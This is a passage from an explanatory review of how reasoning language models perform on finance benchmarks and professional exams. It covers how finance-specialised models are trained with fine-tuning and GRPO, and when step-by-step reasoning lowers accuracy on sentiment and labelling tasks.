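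Some FAMMA questions may have been in the models' training data, so the researchers also tested the models on 103 new questions written by senior finance practitioners. Qwen3-14B scored 31.1% and GPT-4o-mini 10.7%, far below their scores on the main set, but the gap stayed at about 20 points. Earlier exposure to the questions is therefore unlikely to explain the reasoning model's lead, although 103 questions is a small sample.

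### Professional exams

Reasoning models now pass mock versions of all three CFA levels. Patel, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Ace the CFA Exams*, gave nine models 980 mock questions. GPT-4o scored 90.6% on Level I and 73.9% on Level II when asked to reason step by step. GPT-5 scored 96.7% and 92.6%. GPT-5 is also newer and differs from GPT-4o in other ways, so the gap can't be attributed to reasoning alone.

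The step-by-step prompt raised GPT-4's scores at the first two levels by 7.6 to 14.2 points, but it slightly lowered Gemini 3.0 Pro's scores on multiple-choice questions at all three levels. Gemini probably reasoned before answering with either prompt, so the two prompts tested much the same thing.

GPT-5 got 4 of the 24 Level II ethics questions wrong and Grok 4 got 11 wrong, although neither missed a question on quantitative methods. The ethics questions ask whether someone's conduct broke a professional rule, and longer calculations don't help with that.

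Some of the remaining errors are debatable. One question concerns Modigliani and Miller's first proposition, that without taxes a company's value does not depend on its mix of debt and equity. GPT-5's answer, that a rising cost of equity exactly offsets the use of cheaper debt, is at least defensible. The answer marked correct is that shareholders demand a higher return as debt increases, which textbooks usually call the second proposition.

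Differences between models are also harder to see on multiple-choice questions. Shetty, Upadhayaya and colleagues (2025), in *Advanced Financial Reasoning at Scale*, tested 23 models on mock Level III exams, which include written answers. Reasoning models averaged 73.1% on multiple choice and ordinary models 69.4%, a gap of about two questions out of 60. On written answers, marked by a certified human grader, reasoning models averaged 76.0% and ordinary models 62.5%.

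The ordinary group included some very small models, which widens that gap. Grok 3, an ordinary model, scored 77.9% on the written answers, well above DeepSeek-R1's 62.4%. Scores also depend on the grader. The human grader gave the same answers 5.6 points more on average than GPT-4.1. Patel and colleagues used only a language model, o4-mini, to mark written answers. o4-mini may give longer answers higher marks, which could explain part of Gemini 3.0 Pro's rise from 86.6% to 92.0% with the step-by-step prompt.

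High exam scores could also come from memory, since preparation companies sell mock questions and candidates discuss them online. *JFinBench* (Sugiura, Makino and Ishida, 2026) reduced this risk by using 321 questions from six Japanese finance exams held between May and August 2026, after the training cutoffs reported by the models' developers. About 40% of the questions required a written term, figure, form or essay.

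Claude Fable 5 scored 95.8% and GPT-6 Astra 93.6%, so the strongest models can do very well on questions they are unlikely to have seen. Their weakest result was on the tax accountant exam, where Claude Fable 5 scored 79.4%. Most models' errors came mainly from not knowing a fact or rule, and reasoning can't supply a tax rule the model never learned. Calculation errors were rare. GLM 5.3 Flash's score rose from 57.7% to 87.6% when it had a terminal and web access.

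Exam questions should also include all the information needed to answer them, but in FinExam-10K about a quarter were missing a table or case description that the answer depended on. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 85.3% on the full set. All 17 models missed the same 47 questions among those with their full context. On 41 of the questions that every model missed, all the models chose the same wrong option, so they may share a misunderstanding or the answer key may be wrong.

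### More reasoning from the same model

Sugiura and colleagues also ran each model that had a reasoning-effort setting at its lowest and highest levels. More effort raised both the score and the cost for all of these models. Some models without an effective setting, such as Mistral Large 4, occasionally reasoned up to the 131,072-token limit without giving an answer.

On longer tasks, the effect of more reasoning effort depends on the model. *Argo-Bench* (2026) tests agents on large companies' data tasks, which are closer to office work than to exams. The GPT-6 and Claude models improved with every increase in effort, and moving from high to extra-high raised their scores by 1.9 to 11.5 points. Gemini 3.8 Flash rose from 18.3 at low effort to 26.9 at medium, then fell to 26.2 at high.

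Qwen 3.8 Max also peaked at medium effort, at 26.3, and fell to 24.4 at high effort. It can hold less text at once than the other models, and longer reasoning fills that space sooner. All 65 runs that ran out of space were Qwen's. A firm that uses such a model on long filings may get better results with a lower effort setting, because the filings leave less room for reasoning.

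## Does extra training on financial reasoning help?

Extra training on financial reasoning can considerably raise a small model's scores on questions like those it trained on. The gains are often smaller on other questions, and one well-known finance model does worse on several tests than the general model its developers started from.

### How developers make a finance reasoning model

Most developers further train a general model with open weights, meaning that anyone can download its parameters. Liu, Guo and colleagues (2025) describe a typical method in *Fin-R1*. They started with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an ordinary Alibaba model with 7 billion parameters.

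1. They collected financial questions with known answers from public datasets and added postgraduate entrance exams from a Shanghai university.
2. DeepSeek-R1, a model about 100 times larger, answered the questions and wrote out its reasoning.
3. A third model threw out the wrong answers, then graded the remaining traces on criteria such as consistency and relevance. This left 60,091 examples.
4. The small model learned to reproduce these traces and answers token by token. Researchers call this supervised fine-tuning.
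5. A final stage of reinforcement learning followed.

Fine-tuning can only teach the model to imitate DeepSeek-R1, and the filter removes every question that DeepSeek-R1 got wrong. Reinforcement learning can use those questions too, because it needs only the correct answer.

Fin-R1's reward gives an answer one point for putting the reasoning and the result in separate marked sections, and another for being correct. A language model, Qwen2.5-Max, checks correctness because "$46.18 billion" and "46184055450.1" can be the same answer. This makes the reward less strictly verifiable than one from a program that compares two numbers.

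### How GRPO compares answers

Fin-R1's developers used group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a method that DeepSeek's researchers published in 2024. For each question, the model writes a group of *G* answers, and answer *i* receives a reward *rᵢ*. GRPO calculates the group's mean reward *m*, its standard deviation *s*, and an advantage *Aᵢ* for each answer:

*m* = (1/*G*) × Σ *rᵢ*

*s* = √[(1/*G*) × Σ (*rᵢ* − *m*)²]

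*Aᵢ* = (*rᵢ* − *m*) / *s*

One of Liu and colleagues' examples asks for the price-to-earnings ratio of a company with a profit of 2 million yuan, 500,000 shares and a share price of 40 yuan. Earnings per share are 4 yuan, so the ratio is 10. Suppose the model writes four answers and receives a reward of 1 for each correct one:

| Answer | Reward | Reward minus mean | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
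| 10 | 1 | +0.5 | +1 |
| 4 | 0 | −0.5 | −1 |
| 100 | 0 | −0.5 | −1 |
| 10 | 1 | +0.5 | +1 |

The mean reward is 0.5. Every reward is 0.5 away from it, so the standard deviation is also 0.5. Training then makes the text of the first and fourth answers more probable and that of the other two less probable.

If only one of the four answers had been right, its advantage would have been +1.73 and the others' −0.58, so a rare success counts for more. If all four had been right, or all four wrong, every advantage would have been zero and the model would have learned nothing from the question. Similarly, once every answer follows the format, the format point raises all the rewards equally and no longer affects the advantages.

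GRPO also limits how far the model can move in one update. Let *w* be a token's new probability divided by its old one. Each token contributes the following amount to the quantity that the training tries to increase:

min[*w* × *Aᵢ*, clip(*w*, 1 − *ε*, 1 + *ε*) × *Aᵢ*] − *β* × *KL*

The clip function keeps *w* between 1 − *ε* and 1 + *ε*. If *ε* is 0.2 and a token in a correct answer had a probability of 10%, raising it above 12% brings no further gain in that update. *KL* measures how far the model has drifted from its fine-tuned version, and *β* sets the penalty for drifting.

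An older method, PPO, trains a second network to estimate the model's expected reward on each question. GRPO uses the group's average reward instead, which saves memory and computation.

### Rewarding the steps as well as the answer

Every token in an answer receives the same advantage, whether it belongs to a good step or a bad one. Suppose the fourth answer above misread the share count as 5 million, got earnings of 0.4 yuan per share, and then misplaced the decimal point, writing 10 instead of 100. Because the two mistakes cancel out, this answer earns the same +1 as the sound one, and the training makes both mistakes more likely.

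Pan, Liang and Lin (2026), in *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning*, call this kind of reward sparse because it is zero at every token before the last. It therefore gives no direct information about which steps deserve credit.

Liu and colleagues also tried GRPO without fine-tuning first. When they asked that version for the same price-to-earnings ratio, it produced incoherent text that began "P/E ratio apple banana 4 stock". They attribute this to a reward that ignores the reasoning. That can't be the whole explanation, because the answer, 4, was also wrong and would have earned no reward for accuracy.

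A process reward model is a separate model that scores the steps in a model's reasoning. In *Fin-PRM*, Zhu, Zhou and colleagues (2025) built one for finance at Alibaba Cloud. They used 3,000 DeepSeek-R1 traces on multiple-choice questions from CFLUE, a Chinese financial test. They kept only questions that Qwen3-8B answered correctly with reasoning on and incorrectly with it off.

They then labelled every step as good or bad, using three scores between 0 and 1:

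- For importance, a model continued the solution from that step eight times. The score is the share of attempts that reached the right answer.
- For quality, a large language model rated the step's logic and relevance.
- For accuracy, the same large model made two yes-or-no judgements, which count equally. One is whether the step is a valid move towards the answer, and the other is whether its facts agree with experts' explanations of the question.

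The step's overall score is an average of the three scores, with each score *x* weighted in proportion to *eˣ*, so the highest score counts most. A step counts as good if the result is above 0.5. A step with 0.25 for importance, 0.7 for quality and 0.5 for accuracy would fail with a plain average of 0.48, but it passes with the weighted average of 0.52, although it failed one of the two accuracy checks and led to the right answer in only two of eight attempts.

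Good steps can still add up to a wrong answer, so whole traces get a label too:

*trace score* = *correct answer (1 or 0)* + 1.5 × *share of relevant concepts mentioned*

A trace passes if it scores above 1.25. A trace with the right answer needs to mention just over a sixth of the relevant concepts to pass, but one with the wrong answer can also pass if it mentions more than five-sixths of them.

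Zhu and colleagues then trained Qwen3-8B to predict both kinds of label, producing Fin-PRM. Fin-PRM scores a new trace by averaging the step scores and adding the score for the whole trace. They first used it to choose 1,000 traces for fine-tuning Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The table shows accuracy on CFLUE after fine-tuning on traces chosen in different ways.

| How the traces were chosen | Accuracy, % |
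|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 45.3 |
| At random | 43.8 |
| By a 7B process reward model for mathematics | 56.5 |
| By a 72B process reward model for mathematics | 57.1 |
| By Fin-PRM | 58.2 |

Choosing good traces matters, but the finance training accounts for little of the gain, because the larger mathematics model came within 1.1 points of the finance-trained one. Keeping only the traces with correct answers might also have produced much of the gain, but the experiment didn't test this.

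Fin-PRM made more difference in reinforcement learning. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct reached 70.5% on CFLUE when the reward combined Fin-PRM's scores with the correctness of the answer, 3.3 points higher than when the reward depended on correctness alone. With the 7B mathematics model as the reward, accuracy fell sharply late in training.

These results suggest that scoring the steps helps a model get more final answers right, but they don't show whether the steps themselves became more accurate. The step labels also come almost entirely from other language models, which can make the same mistakes as the model being trained.

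### What the developers report

Fin-R1, DianJin-R1 and Fin-o1 all came out in 2025, and all start from Alibaba's Qwen models.

| Model | Starting model | Training material | What earns a reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fin-R1 | Qwen2.5, 7B | 60,091 examples with traces from DeepSeek-R1 | Correct answer, format |
| DianJin-R1 | Qwen2.5, 7B and 32B | Financial questions, including FinQA | Correct answer, format |
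| Fin-o1 | Qwen3, 8B and 14B | 9,186 examples with traces from GPT-4o | Correct answer, logic, format, long documents |

*DianJin-R1* (2025) reports that its models beat comparable models without reasoning, especially on complex financial tasks.

In *Fin-o1*, Qian, Wang and colleagues (2025) took more care over the reasoning traces than the other two teams. GPT-4o wrote a solution, a second copy checked it, and the first copy revised its earlier steps if the checker found a mistake. The team then removed every question that Llama 3.1 8B could already solve. They used 7,686 examples for fine-tuning and 1,500 for GRPO. During GRPO, GPT-4o also judged whether the reasoning was correct, and correct answers about documents of more than 8,192 tokens received a bonus.

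The next table shows the average scores that Liu et al. and Qian et al. report for their own models. The scores in the two columns come from different tests, so only changes within a column are meaningful.

| Training | Fin-R1, five tests | Fin-o1-8B, four tests |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 65.6 | 52.3 |
| GRPO only | 67.8 | not reported |
| Fine-tuning only | 71.9 | 58.6 |
| Fine-tuning, then GRPO | 75.2 | 60.0 |

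Most of the improvement came from imitating a stronger model's reasoning traces. Reinforcement learning with GRPO added 3.3 points to Fin-R1 and 1.4 to Fin-o1-8B. Qian and colleagues conclude that GRPO works better than PPO, which slightly lowered the average score. But they rewarded PPO only for correct answers, and GRPO's richer reward could explain the difference just as well as the method could.

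The steps in the training examples also mattered. When Qian and colleagues fine-tuned on only the questions and answers, the average was 51.9%, slightly below the starting model's.

Some of the headline comparisons overstate the new models' advantage. Liu and colleagues say that Fin-R1 beats other models of its size by more than 17 points, but that is its lead over a distilled version of DeepSeek-R1 that scored only 58.0%. Fin-R1 gained 9.6 points over its own starting model. Qian and colleagues rank Fin-o1-14B above DeepSeek-R1, by 61.1% to 60.9%. One more correct answer from DeepSeek-R1 on their smaller long-document test, which has 100 questions, would reverse that order.

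### Other teams' tests

Qian and colleagues also tested Fin-R1 and the smaller DianJin-R1. They used FinQA and three other sets of questions. DM-Simplong and DM-Complong cover long financial reports, with one table per question in DM-Simplong and several in DM-Complong. XBRL-Math tests whether models can apply financial formulas to data from company filings. The table shows the percentage of correct answers, with each finance model listed below the model it was trained from.

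| Model | FinQA | DM-Simplong | DM-Complong | XBRL-Math |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 55.4 | 41.0 | 17.7 | 42.2 |
| Fin-R1 | 58.7 | 37.0 | 13.7 | 30.0 |
| DianJin-R1-7B | 60.2 | 35.0 | 14.7 | 83.3 |
| Qwen3-8B | 62.1 | 46.0 | 17.7 | 83.3 |
| Fin-o1-8B | 73.0 | 56.0 | 26.3 | 84.4 |

Fin-R1 beat its starting model only on FinQA. DianJin-R1 also did worse than its starting model on both sets of long reports, but its score on XBRL-Math nearly doubled. Qian and colleagues had a competing model to promote, so these results need independent confirmation.

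Fin-R1 got 52.8% of the final answers right on *FinChain* (2025), a benchmark that generates its problems from Python templates, while Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct got 65.4%. Qian and colleagues attribute Fin-R1's losses on long reports to the short examples in its training data. That can't explain the FinChain result, because those problems don't require searching a long document.

Fin-o1 also had a less favorable outside test, in which Zhao and colleagues found it slightly less accurate than Qwen3-8B on their baijiu reports. They called the test preliminary and did not report the scores. The test was also poorly suited to showing an improvement, because Qwen3-8B got almost none of the calculations across financial statements right.

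*RealFin* (2026), which uses questions from professional exams, reports more favourable results, with gains for Fin-R1 on quantitative questions. The larger DianJin-R1 scored 74.8% on *RealFin*'s original English CFA questions, one of the better results among open finance models.

### Why the results disagree

Training on questions like those in the test probably explains much of the disagreement. Fin-o1's training set drew on FinQA and on DocMath-Eval, the source of both long-report tests. Fin-o1-8B gained 9 to 11 points on those three tests. On XBRL-Math, which was not in the training set, the 8B and 14B versions each gained 1.1 points, or one question out of 90.

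A model can learn a test's conventions without getting better at finance. The corrected answer keys in FinanceReasoning showed that scores on older question sets depend heavily on units, signs and decimal places. Fine-tuning Qwen3-8B on the questions and answers without reasoning raised its FinQA score by 4.4 points but lowered its XBRL-Math score by 8.9. This is what one would expect if the model had learned FinQA's answer conventions and lost some of its ability to work through a formula. Even the full Fin-o1-8B did no better on FinQA than ordinary models such as DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen2.5-32B.

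Fin-R1's results show a similar pattern. In its developers' five tests, it gained 16 points on FinQA and 14 on a held-out part of Finance-Instruct, but lost 4 on Ant_Finance. Both datasets on which it gained also supplied training questions. Fin-R1 trained partly on exam questions too, which may help explain RealFin's more favourable result.

Scores also depend on prompts and marking. Fin-R1 scored 76.0% on FinQA in its developers' test but 58.7% in Qian and colleagues' test. Its starting model also scored lower in the second test, but only by about 5 points. Fin-R1 may depend more on the prompt and answer format used in its training. A firm that adopts such a model would need to copy its developers' settings closely.

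### Does general reasoning transfer to finance?

Qian and colleagues conclude that training on general reasoning does not transfer to finance. They compared Qwen2.5-32B, an ordinary model, with three models of the same size that other teams had trained to reason, mostly on mathematics and similar problems.

| Model | FinQA | DM-Simplong | DM-Complong | XBRL-Math |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 73.1 | 56.0 | 30.0 | 65.6 |
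| QwQ-32B | 61.2 | 46.0 | 20.0 | 84.4 |
| S1-32B | 66.8 | 53.0 | 24.0 | 84.4 |
| Limo | 63.4 | 45.0 | 15.3 | 61.1 |

Their conclusion is too broad, because general reasoning seems to carry over when the task is to apply a formula. Two of the three reasoning models gained 19 points on XBRL-Math, where the question supplies the formula and the data. All three lost points on FinQA and on the long reports, where the model has to find the right figures first.

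DianJin-R1's improvement on XBRL-Math may have the same cause. The model scored 83.3%, about what Qwen3-8B and the two general reasoning models scored without specialized training in finance, so learning to reason may explain more of the improvement than learning about finance.

The losses on FinQA may also be overstated, because faulty answer keys can obscure a reasoning model's advantage. Faulty keys are less likely to explain the losses on long reports, where reasoning models may reach their token limit or lose track of the relevant table.

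### Newer finance models

In September 2026, the Chinese payments company Ant Group released the weights of a much larger finance model. According to its model page, *Ling-3.0-flash-Fin*, the model has 124 billion parameters but uses only 5.1 billion for each token, and it can hold 256,000 tokens at once. Ant Group designed it to work as an agent that searches for sources, reconciles figures across filings and updates valuation spreadsheets.

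The training also goes beyond questions with known answers. 凤凰网's *蚂蚁百灵推出金融增强模型Ling-3.0-flash-Fin，下周开源* (2026), a Chinese news report, says Ant Group built Ling-3.0-flash-Fin from its general model, Ling-3.0-flash, through further training on financial text, training on financial tasks, and practice with tools.

The best detailed comparison comes from Ant Group's own researchers. In *FinFIRST*, Wang, Xiang and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models on 123 research tasks written by finance experts. The models had web search and Python, and passed a task only if they met every criterion for sources, data and calculation.

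| Model | Tasks passed, % | Source criteria, % | Calculation and answer criteria, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 71.5 | 88.7 | 81.6 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 69.1 | 89.6 | 82.7 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 55.3 | 76.8 | 66.9 |
| Ling-3.0-flash-Fin | 52.9 | 82.5 | 61.3 |

The finance model ranked ninth by tasks passed, with three fewer than the general Qwen3.8-27B. Its best ranking was fourth, for finding suitable sources, and 90% of its correct answers had complete supporting evidence. It was weaker at calculating and presenting the answer. The result is more believable because the company behind the model published it, and companies rarely publish tests in which their own product ranks this low.

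The test did not include Ling-3.0-flash, so it can't show how much the financial training helped. The news report gives a before-and-after figure, a rise from 38 to 41 on the Intelligence Index of the testing firm Artificial Analysis, but that index measures general ability.

Artificial Analysis later published its own scores. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Ant Group's Free Finance AI Model Lands on the Efficiency Frontier* (2026) quotes 23 on the Intelligence Index, probably from a different version, and 24 on an index for finance. Artificial Analysis' *Finance & Accounting Index* uses parts of its general tests that resemble finance work. Neither score can be used to measure the benefit of the extra training without a score for Ling-3.0-flash under the same conditions.

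### When is a specialised model worth using?

Frontier models are more accurate on FinFIRST, so the main reasons to use a specialised model are cost and privacy. The hosting company DeepInfra lists *Ling-3.0-flash-Fin* at $0.06 per million input tokens and $0.18 per million output tokens. At those prices, reading 200,000 tokens of filings and writing a 5,000-token answer costs about 1.3 cents. An agent costs more because it rereads much of the same material at each turn.

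Ant Group (2026) also points out that firms can run the model privately and connect it to their own databases. This matters to a bank that can't send client records or unpublished deal documents to an outside provider. The hardware is still a serious expense, because at the 16-bit precision of Ant Group's release, the weights alone take about 250 gigabytes, compared with about 14 for a 7B model such as Fin-R1.

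But these advantages come from the model's efficient design and open weights, which general models can have too. Ling-3.0-flash is the same size as its finance version and runs on the same software. In October 2026, Ant Group also released the weights of a newer general model with 560 billion parameters (TechNode, *Ant Group open-sources 560-billion-parameter Ling-3.1-flash AI model*, 2026). A bank that needs privacy can therefore choose a general model, and it should test any finance version against the original on the bank's own documents.

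Extra training may be more useful when a firm does it on its own material. Fine-tuning seems good at teaching a model the conventions of a particular set of questions. That inflates scores on public tests, but it could help a firm that always calculates receivable days from average balances, reports in thousands of euros and uses its own definition of debt. If the firm has only a few such rules, giving a general model written instructions would be cheaper to try first. Ant Group advises professionals to review its finance model's key assumptions, valuations and investment conclusions.

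## When does reasoning make financial judgements worse?

Reasoning can hurt performance on tasks that need little calculation, such as deciding whether a sentence is good or bad news for a company. The clearest losses come from OpenAI models of 2024 and 2025, and some other models did better with reasoning. The answer keys record how people labelled each text under particular rules, so a model that breaks those rules can be marked wrong even if it understood the text.

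Researchers call extra reasoning overthinking when it lowers accuracy or adds cost without benefit. Whether this happens depends partly on the task. For example, *FinSheet-Bench* (2026) reports that reasoning raised GPT-5.2's accuracy on financial spreadsheets by about 23 points.

### What the human labels record

The usual test of financial sentiment is the Financial PhraseBank, a set of about 4,800 sentences from news on companies listed in Helsinki. In *Good Debt or Bad Debt*, Malo, Takala and colleagues (2013) recruited 16 annotators, 13 of them master's students at a business school, to label the sentences as positive, negative or neutral for the company's stock price. Five to eight people labelled each sentence, and the majority label became the answer.

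The instructions told the annotators to judge each sentence only by what it explicitly said, without speculating or using what they already knew about the company.

All 16 annotators also labelled the same 150 sentences, and pairs of them agreed 74.9% of the time on average. They almost always agreed on whether a sentence was positive or negative, but agreed only 75.2% of the time on whether it was positive or neutral. Companies often describe themselves in flattering terms, and the annotators differed on when this counted as good news.

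### The BlackRock study

In June 2025, two researchers at the asset manager BlackRock tested whether reasoning helps models to match these labels. Vamvourellis and Mehta (2025), in *Reasoning or Overthinking*, gave 4,845 PhraseBank sentences to two ordinary models, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, and one reasoning model, o3-mini. The prompt told the model to act as a financial expert and asked whether the headline was good or bad for the stock price in the short term. The model could answer yes, no or unknown, which counted as positive, negative or neutral. There were four versions of the prompt:

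- Direct: give only the answer.
- Short reasoning: reason briefly, then answer.
- Long reasoning: reason at length, then answer.
- Label first: answer, then explain in one or two sentences.

They scored the answers by macro F1, which combines two measures for each label. Precision is the share of the model's "positive" labels that are right, and recall is the share of truly positive sentences that the model finds. F1 combines them:

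*F1* = 2 × *precision* × *recall* / (*precision* + *recall*)

When GPT-4o answered directly, it labelled 34.6% of all sentences positive. The annotators labelled 28.2% positive, and both gave that label to the same 22.7%. For the positive class, GPT-4o's precision was therefore 0.66, its recall 0.80 and its F1 0.72. Its F1 was 0.81 for negative and 0.79 for neutral, and its macro F1, the plain average of all three, was 0.78. Macro F1 matters because a model that labelled every sentence neutral would be right 59% of the time, but its macro F1 would be only 0.25.

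The table shows macro F1 for the sentences on which all annotators agreed and for those on which only 50–65% did.

| Model | Annotators who agreed | Direct | Short reasoning | Long reasoning | Label first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100% | 0.895 | 0.841 | 0.866 | 0.865 |
| | 50–65% | 0.561 | 0.548 | 0.505 | 0.560 |
| GPT-4.1 | 100% | 0.890 | 0.776 | 0.799 | 0.830 |
| | 50–65% | 0.552 | 0.504 | 0.534 | 0.537 |
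| o3-mini | 100% | 0.797 | 0.776 | 0.784 | 0.825 |
| | 50–65% | 0.504 | 0.482 | 0.506 | 0.542 |

On the unanimous sentences, long reasoning lowered GPT-4.1's score from 0.890 to 0.799 and GPT-4o's from 0.895 to 0.866. Short reasoning lowered scores even more than long reasoning did, so the harm doesn't simply grow with the amount of reasoning requested.

The "direct" scores for o3-mini are misleading because it reasons internally whatever the prompt. For one sentence, it used 529 tokens to give a one-word verdict, while GPT-4o used 10. The study therefore can't show how o3-mini would perform without reasoning, and the model's low scores may have causes other than reasoning, such as its small size.

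### Does it help to give the label first?

The label-first prompt beat both reasoning prompts at every level of annotator agreement for GPT-4.1 and o3-mini. For GPT-4o, it did so only on sentences where fewer than 75% of annotators agreed. Vamvourellis and Mehta conclude that judging quickly and explaining afterwards is closer to how people label sentences.

When an ordinary model writes the label before the explanation, the explanation can't change the label. Yet GPT-4.1's score on the unanimous sentences fell from 0.890 when it answered directly to 0.830 when it gave the label first and then explained it. The difference must come from the prompts, which vary in wording as well as in whether they ask for an explanation. Some of the loss with the reasoning prompts may have the same cause.

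The results for o3-mini support the same conclusion. It reasons before writing the label under every prompt, but the label-first prompt still raised its score from 0.797 to 0.825.

### Ambiguous sentences and long answers

Vamvourellis and Mehta suggest that reasoning does less harm when a sentence is ambiguous. This fits the results for GPT-4.1, whose loss from long reasoning shrank from 0.091 on the unanimous sentences to 0.018 on the most disputed ones, but GPT-4o's loss grew from 0.029 to 0.056. Neither model did better by reasoning first at any level of agreement or reading difficulty.

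Longer answers also tended to be less accurate. With the long-reasoning prompt, GPT-4.1 scored 0.820 on the fifth of sentences with the shortest answers and 0.490 on the fifth with the longest. The score for o3-mini fell from 0.850 to 0.446. GPT-4o was an exception with the label-first prompt, where its score rose from 0.704 to 0.754.

This doesn't show that length causes mistakes, because a difficult sentence can lead to both a long answer and a wrong one. A better test would take the sentences that drew the longest reasoning and check how well the same model labelled them without step-by-step reasoning.

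### Bad reasoning or a different standard?

A model may reason its way from a right answer to a wrong one, or apply a sensible standard that the annotators didn't use. The BlackRock study contains examples of both.

One sentence describes a property company that acquires, owns and operates offices in four American cities. GPT-4o correctly labelled the sentence neutral when it answered directly. With long reasoning, it mistook the description for news of an expansion and labelled the sentence positive. *Task Complexity Matters* (Huang and Wang, 2026) describes similar mistakes with film reviews, where a model reasons at length about a minor weakness in a clearly favourable review and sometimes changes its answer.

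In a different case, an airline's passenger traffic rose by 3.2% and its capacity by 12.2%. Every annotator labelled this positive. GPT-4o also labelled it positive when it answered directly, but with short reasoning it answered negative, because capacity had grown faster than demand. If 75% of the seats had been full before, only about 69% would be full now. An airline analyst might well prefer the negative label, even though it counts as an error when compared with the annotators' labels.

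In a third example, net sales rose by 1% to €29m, helped by €5.1m from businesses acquired in the previous period. Annotators labelled this positive, and GPT-4.1 agreed when it answered directly but chose negative after brief reasoning. If the previous year's figure included none of the acquired sales, sales in the rest of the business had fallen by about 17%.

GPT-4.1's errors suggest that the different standard accounts for a good part of its loss. With short reasoning, it labelled more of the sentences that the annotators considered neutral as positive or negative, and the share of all sentences that it correctly called neutral fell from 41.0% to 30.4%. It hadn't become worse at recognising good news, since it found slightly more of the positive sentences than before.

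The prompts probably encouraged this. The annotators were instructed not to speculate, but the models were prompted to act as a stock-picking expert, with no such instruction. Asking for reasoning also invites speculation, which a direct answer leaves little room for. Running the same prompts with the annotators' instructions added would show how much of the loss remains.

Unanimous labels show that the annotators applied their rules in the same way, but not which answer is better. Those rules produced a positive label for an airline whose planes were getting emptier.

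Some judgements that seem to need reasoning don't need written steps. For example, one sentence reported a quarterly loss €0.3m smaller than the previous quarter's. Two versions of FinBERT, a much smaller model trained for financial sentiment, classified it as negative, apparently because of the word "loss". All three OpenAI models classified it as positive with every prompt.

### Names and headlines

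*Does Explicit Reasoning Help in Finance?*, a workshop paper from the machine-learning conference ICLR 2026, compared direct answers with explicit reasoning on three tasks. Reasoning brought little or no gain in classifying headlines and judging sentiment, and it substantially lowered accuracy in named-entity recognition (marking the companies, people, places and similar items in a text). The researchers attribute this loss mainly to a mismatch between the models' answers and the datasets' labelling conventions.

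A training example in *Instruction Finetuning LLaMA-3-8B Model Using LoRA for Financial Named Entity Recognition* (2026) shows how arbitrary such conventions can be. The sentence reports that Regions agreed to sell Morgan Keegan and related affiliates to Raymond James Financial, Inc., and gives the buyer's short name in parentheses. The answer key treats the full name and the parenthetical short name as one company name. A model that listed "Raymond James" separately, or added the affiliates, would have interpreted the sale correctly but wouldn't match the key.

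A model can't work out an unstated convention just by reasoning more. In the workshop study, carefully written instructions improved results significantly and consistently, as expected if the models mainly lacked the rules.

Results from Georgia Tech's *FLaME*, a broad test of financial language tasks, are more favourable to reasoning. They cover models from 2024 and early 2025. The first three columns show F1 and the last shows accuracy.

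| Model | PhraseBank sentiment | Named entities | Federal Reserve stance | Headlines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 (ordinary) | 0.814 | 0.790 | 0.578 | 0.729 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (reasoning) | 0.902 | 0.807 | 0.670 | 0.769 |
| GPT-4o (ordinary) | 0.928 | 0.766 | 0.664 | 0.824 |
| OpenAI o1-mini (reasoning) | 0.917 | 0.761 | 0.635 | 0.769 |

R1 beat V3 on all four tasks, while o1-mini trailed GPT-4o on all four. The DeepSeek models are again the better-matched pair, but V3 scored oddly low on sentiment and headlines, where the far smaller Gemma 2 9B scored 0.940 and 0.856. Some of R1's lead may therefore reflect a problem with V3's prompts or output format. Running the whole set of tests cost about 11 times as much with R1 as with V3.

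### A speaker's stance

Sentiment analysis gives one label to a whole sentence, but the same sentence can be good news about sales and bad news about debt. Stance detection labels the sentence separately for each target. Gyawali, Caragea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Large Language Models for Stance Detection on Financial Targets*, tested language models on this task with sentences about debt, earnings per share and sales from the annual reports and earnings calls of two companies, 3M and Mativ.

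Reasoning helped when the researchers added it to the labelled examples in the prompt. Examples that showed the reasoning behind the label raised accuracy by 4.2 points on average across four models, compared with plain labelled examples. Mistral Small 3, the weakest of the four, gained the most, and GPT-4.1-mini, the strongest, gained the least.

Some of these sentences require a small calculation. One reports that a company, either 3M or Mativ, had a debt-to-capital ratio of 59.0% at the end of 2022 and 65.1% a year earlier. The label is positive because the company had reduced its reliance on debt. Llama 3.3 labelled the sentence neutral, on the grounds that it only stated two ratios. Comparing the two figures in writing could have prevented this mistake.

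Worked examples also teach the model the labelling rules, which simply asking it to think step by step doesn't. The gain therefore fits the workshop study's finding about precise instructions, and it doesn't show that reasoning would have helped without the examples.

The stance labels may also favour reasoning, because OpenAI's o3-pro, a reasoning model, produced them along with a justification for each. People who reviewed its work on Mativ's earnings calls agreed with more than 97% of the justifications, but they saw the model's answer before judging it, which makes agreement more likely. Reasoned examples helped on the stance data, whereas direct answers best matched the PhraseBank labels, which came from people judging sentences by their surface meaning.

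### Do the losses persist in newer models?

Tests that switch reasoning on and off in the same model show less harm than comparisons between models. Huang and Wang tested general sentiment on film reviews with two possible labels, product reviews with five and social-media posts with 27 emotions. The largest drop in accuracy was on film reviews, where the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 scored 78.0% and V3 scored 97.9%. Both scored 99.3% when the prompt included examples, so R1 could clearly judge the reviews.

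They also tested seven models with thinking on and off, both without examples and with the best number of examples. Thinking raised the score in 9 of 14 comparisons on film reviews, 6 of 14 on product reviews and 12 of 14 on emotions. But many of the gains on film reviews were below one point, and thinking usually made the models several times slower.

Reasoning doesn't affect all newer models in the same way. *Entertain, then Cancel* (2026) examines how models interpret words such as "some". People usually take "some directors resigned" to mean that not all of them did, although the sentence would still be literally true if they all had. Qwen3-8B recognised this kind of implied meaning every time without thinking, but only 80% of the time with a small thinking budget. Claude Opus 4.8 moved slightly towards the human reading when it reasoned. Even a model that reads too literally may do well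 when the labels are matters of fact. In *AstroAlertBench* (2026), a test of classifying astronomical events, thinking raised Claude Opus 4.7's accuracy by 11.7 points.

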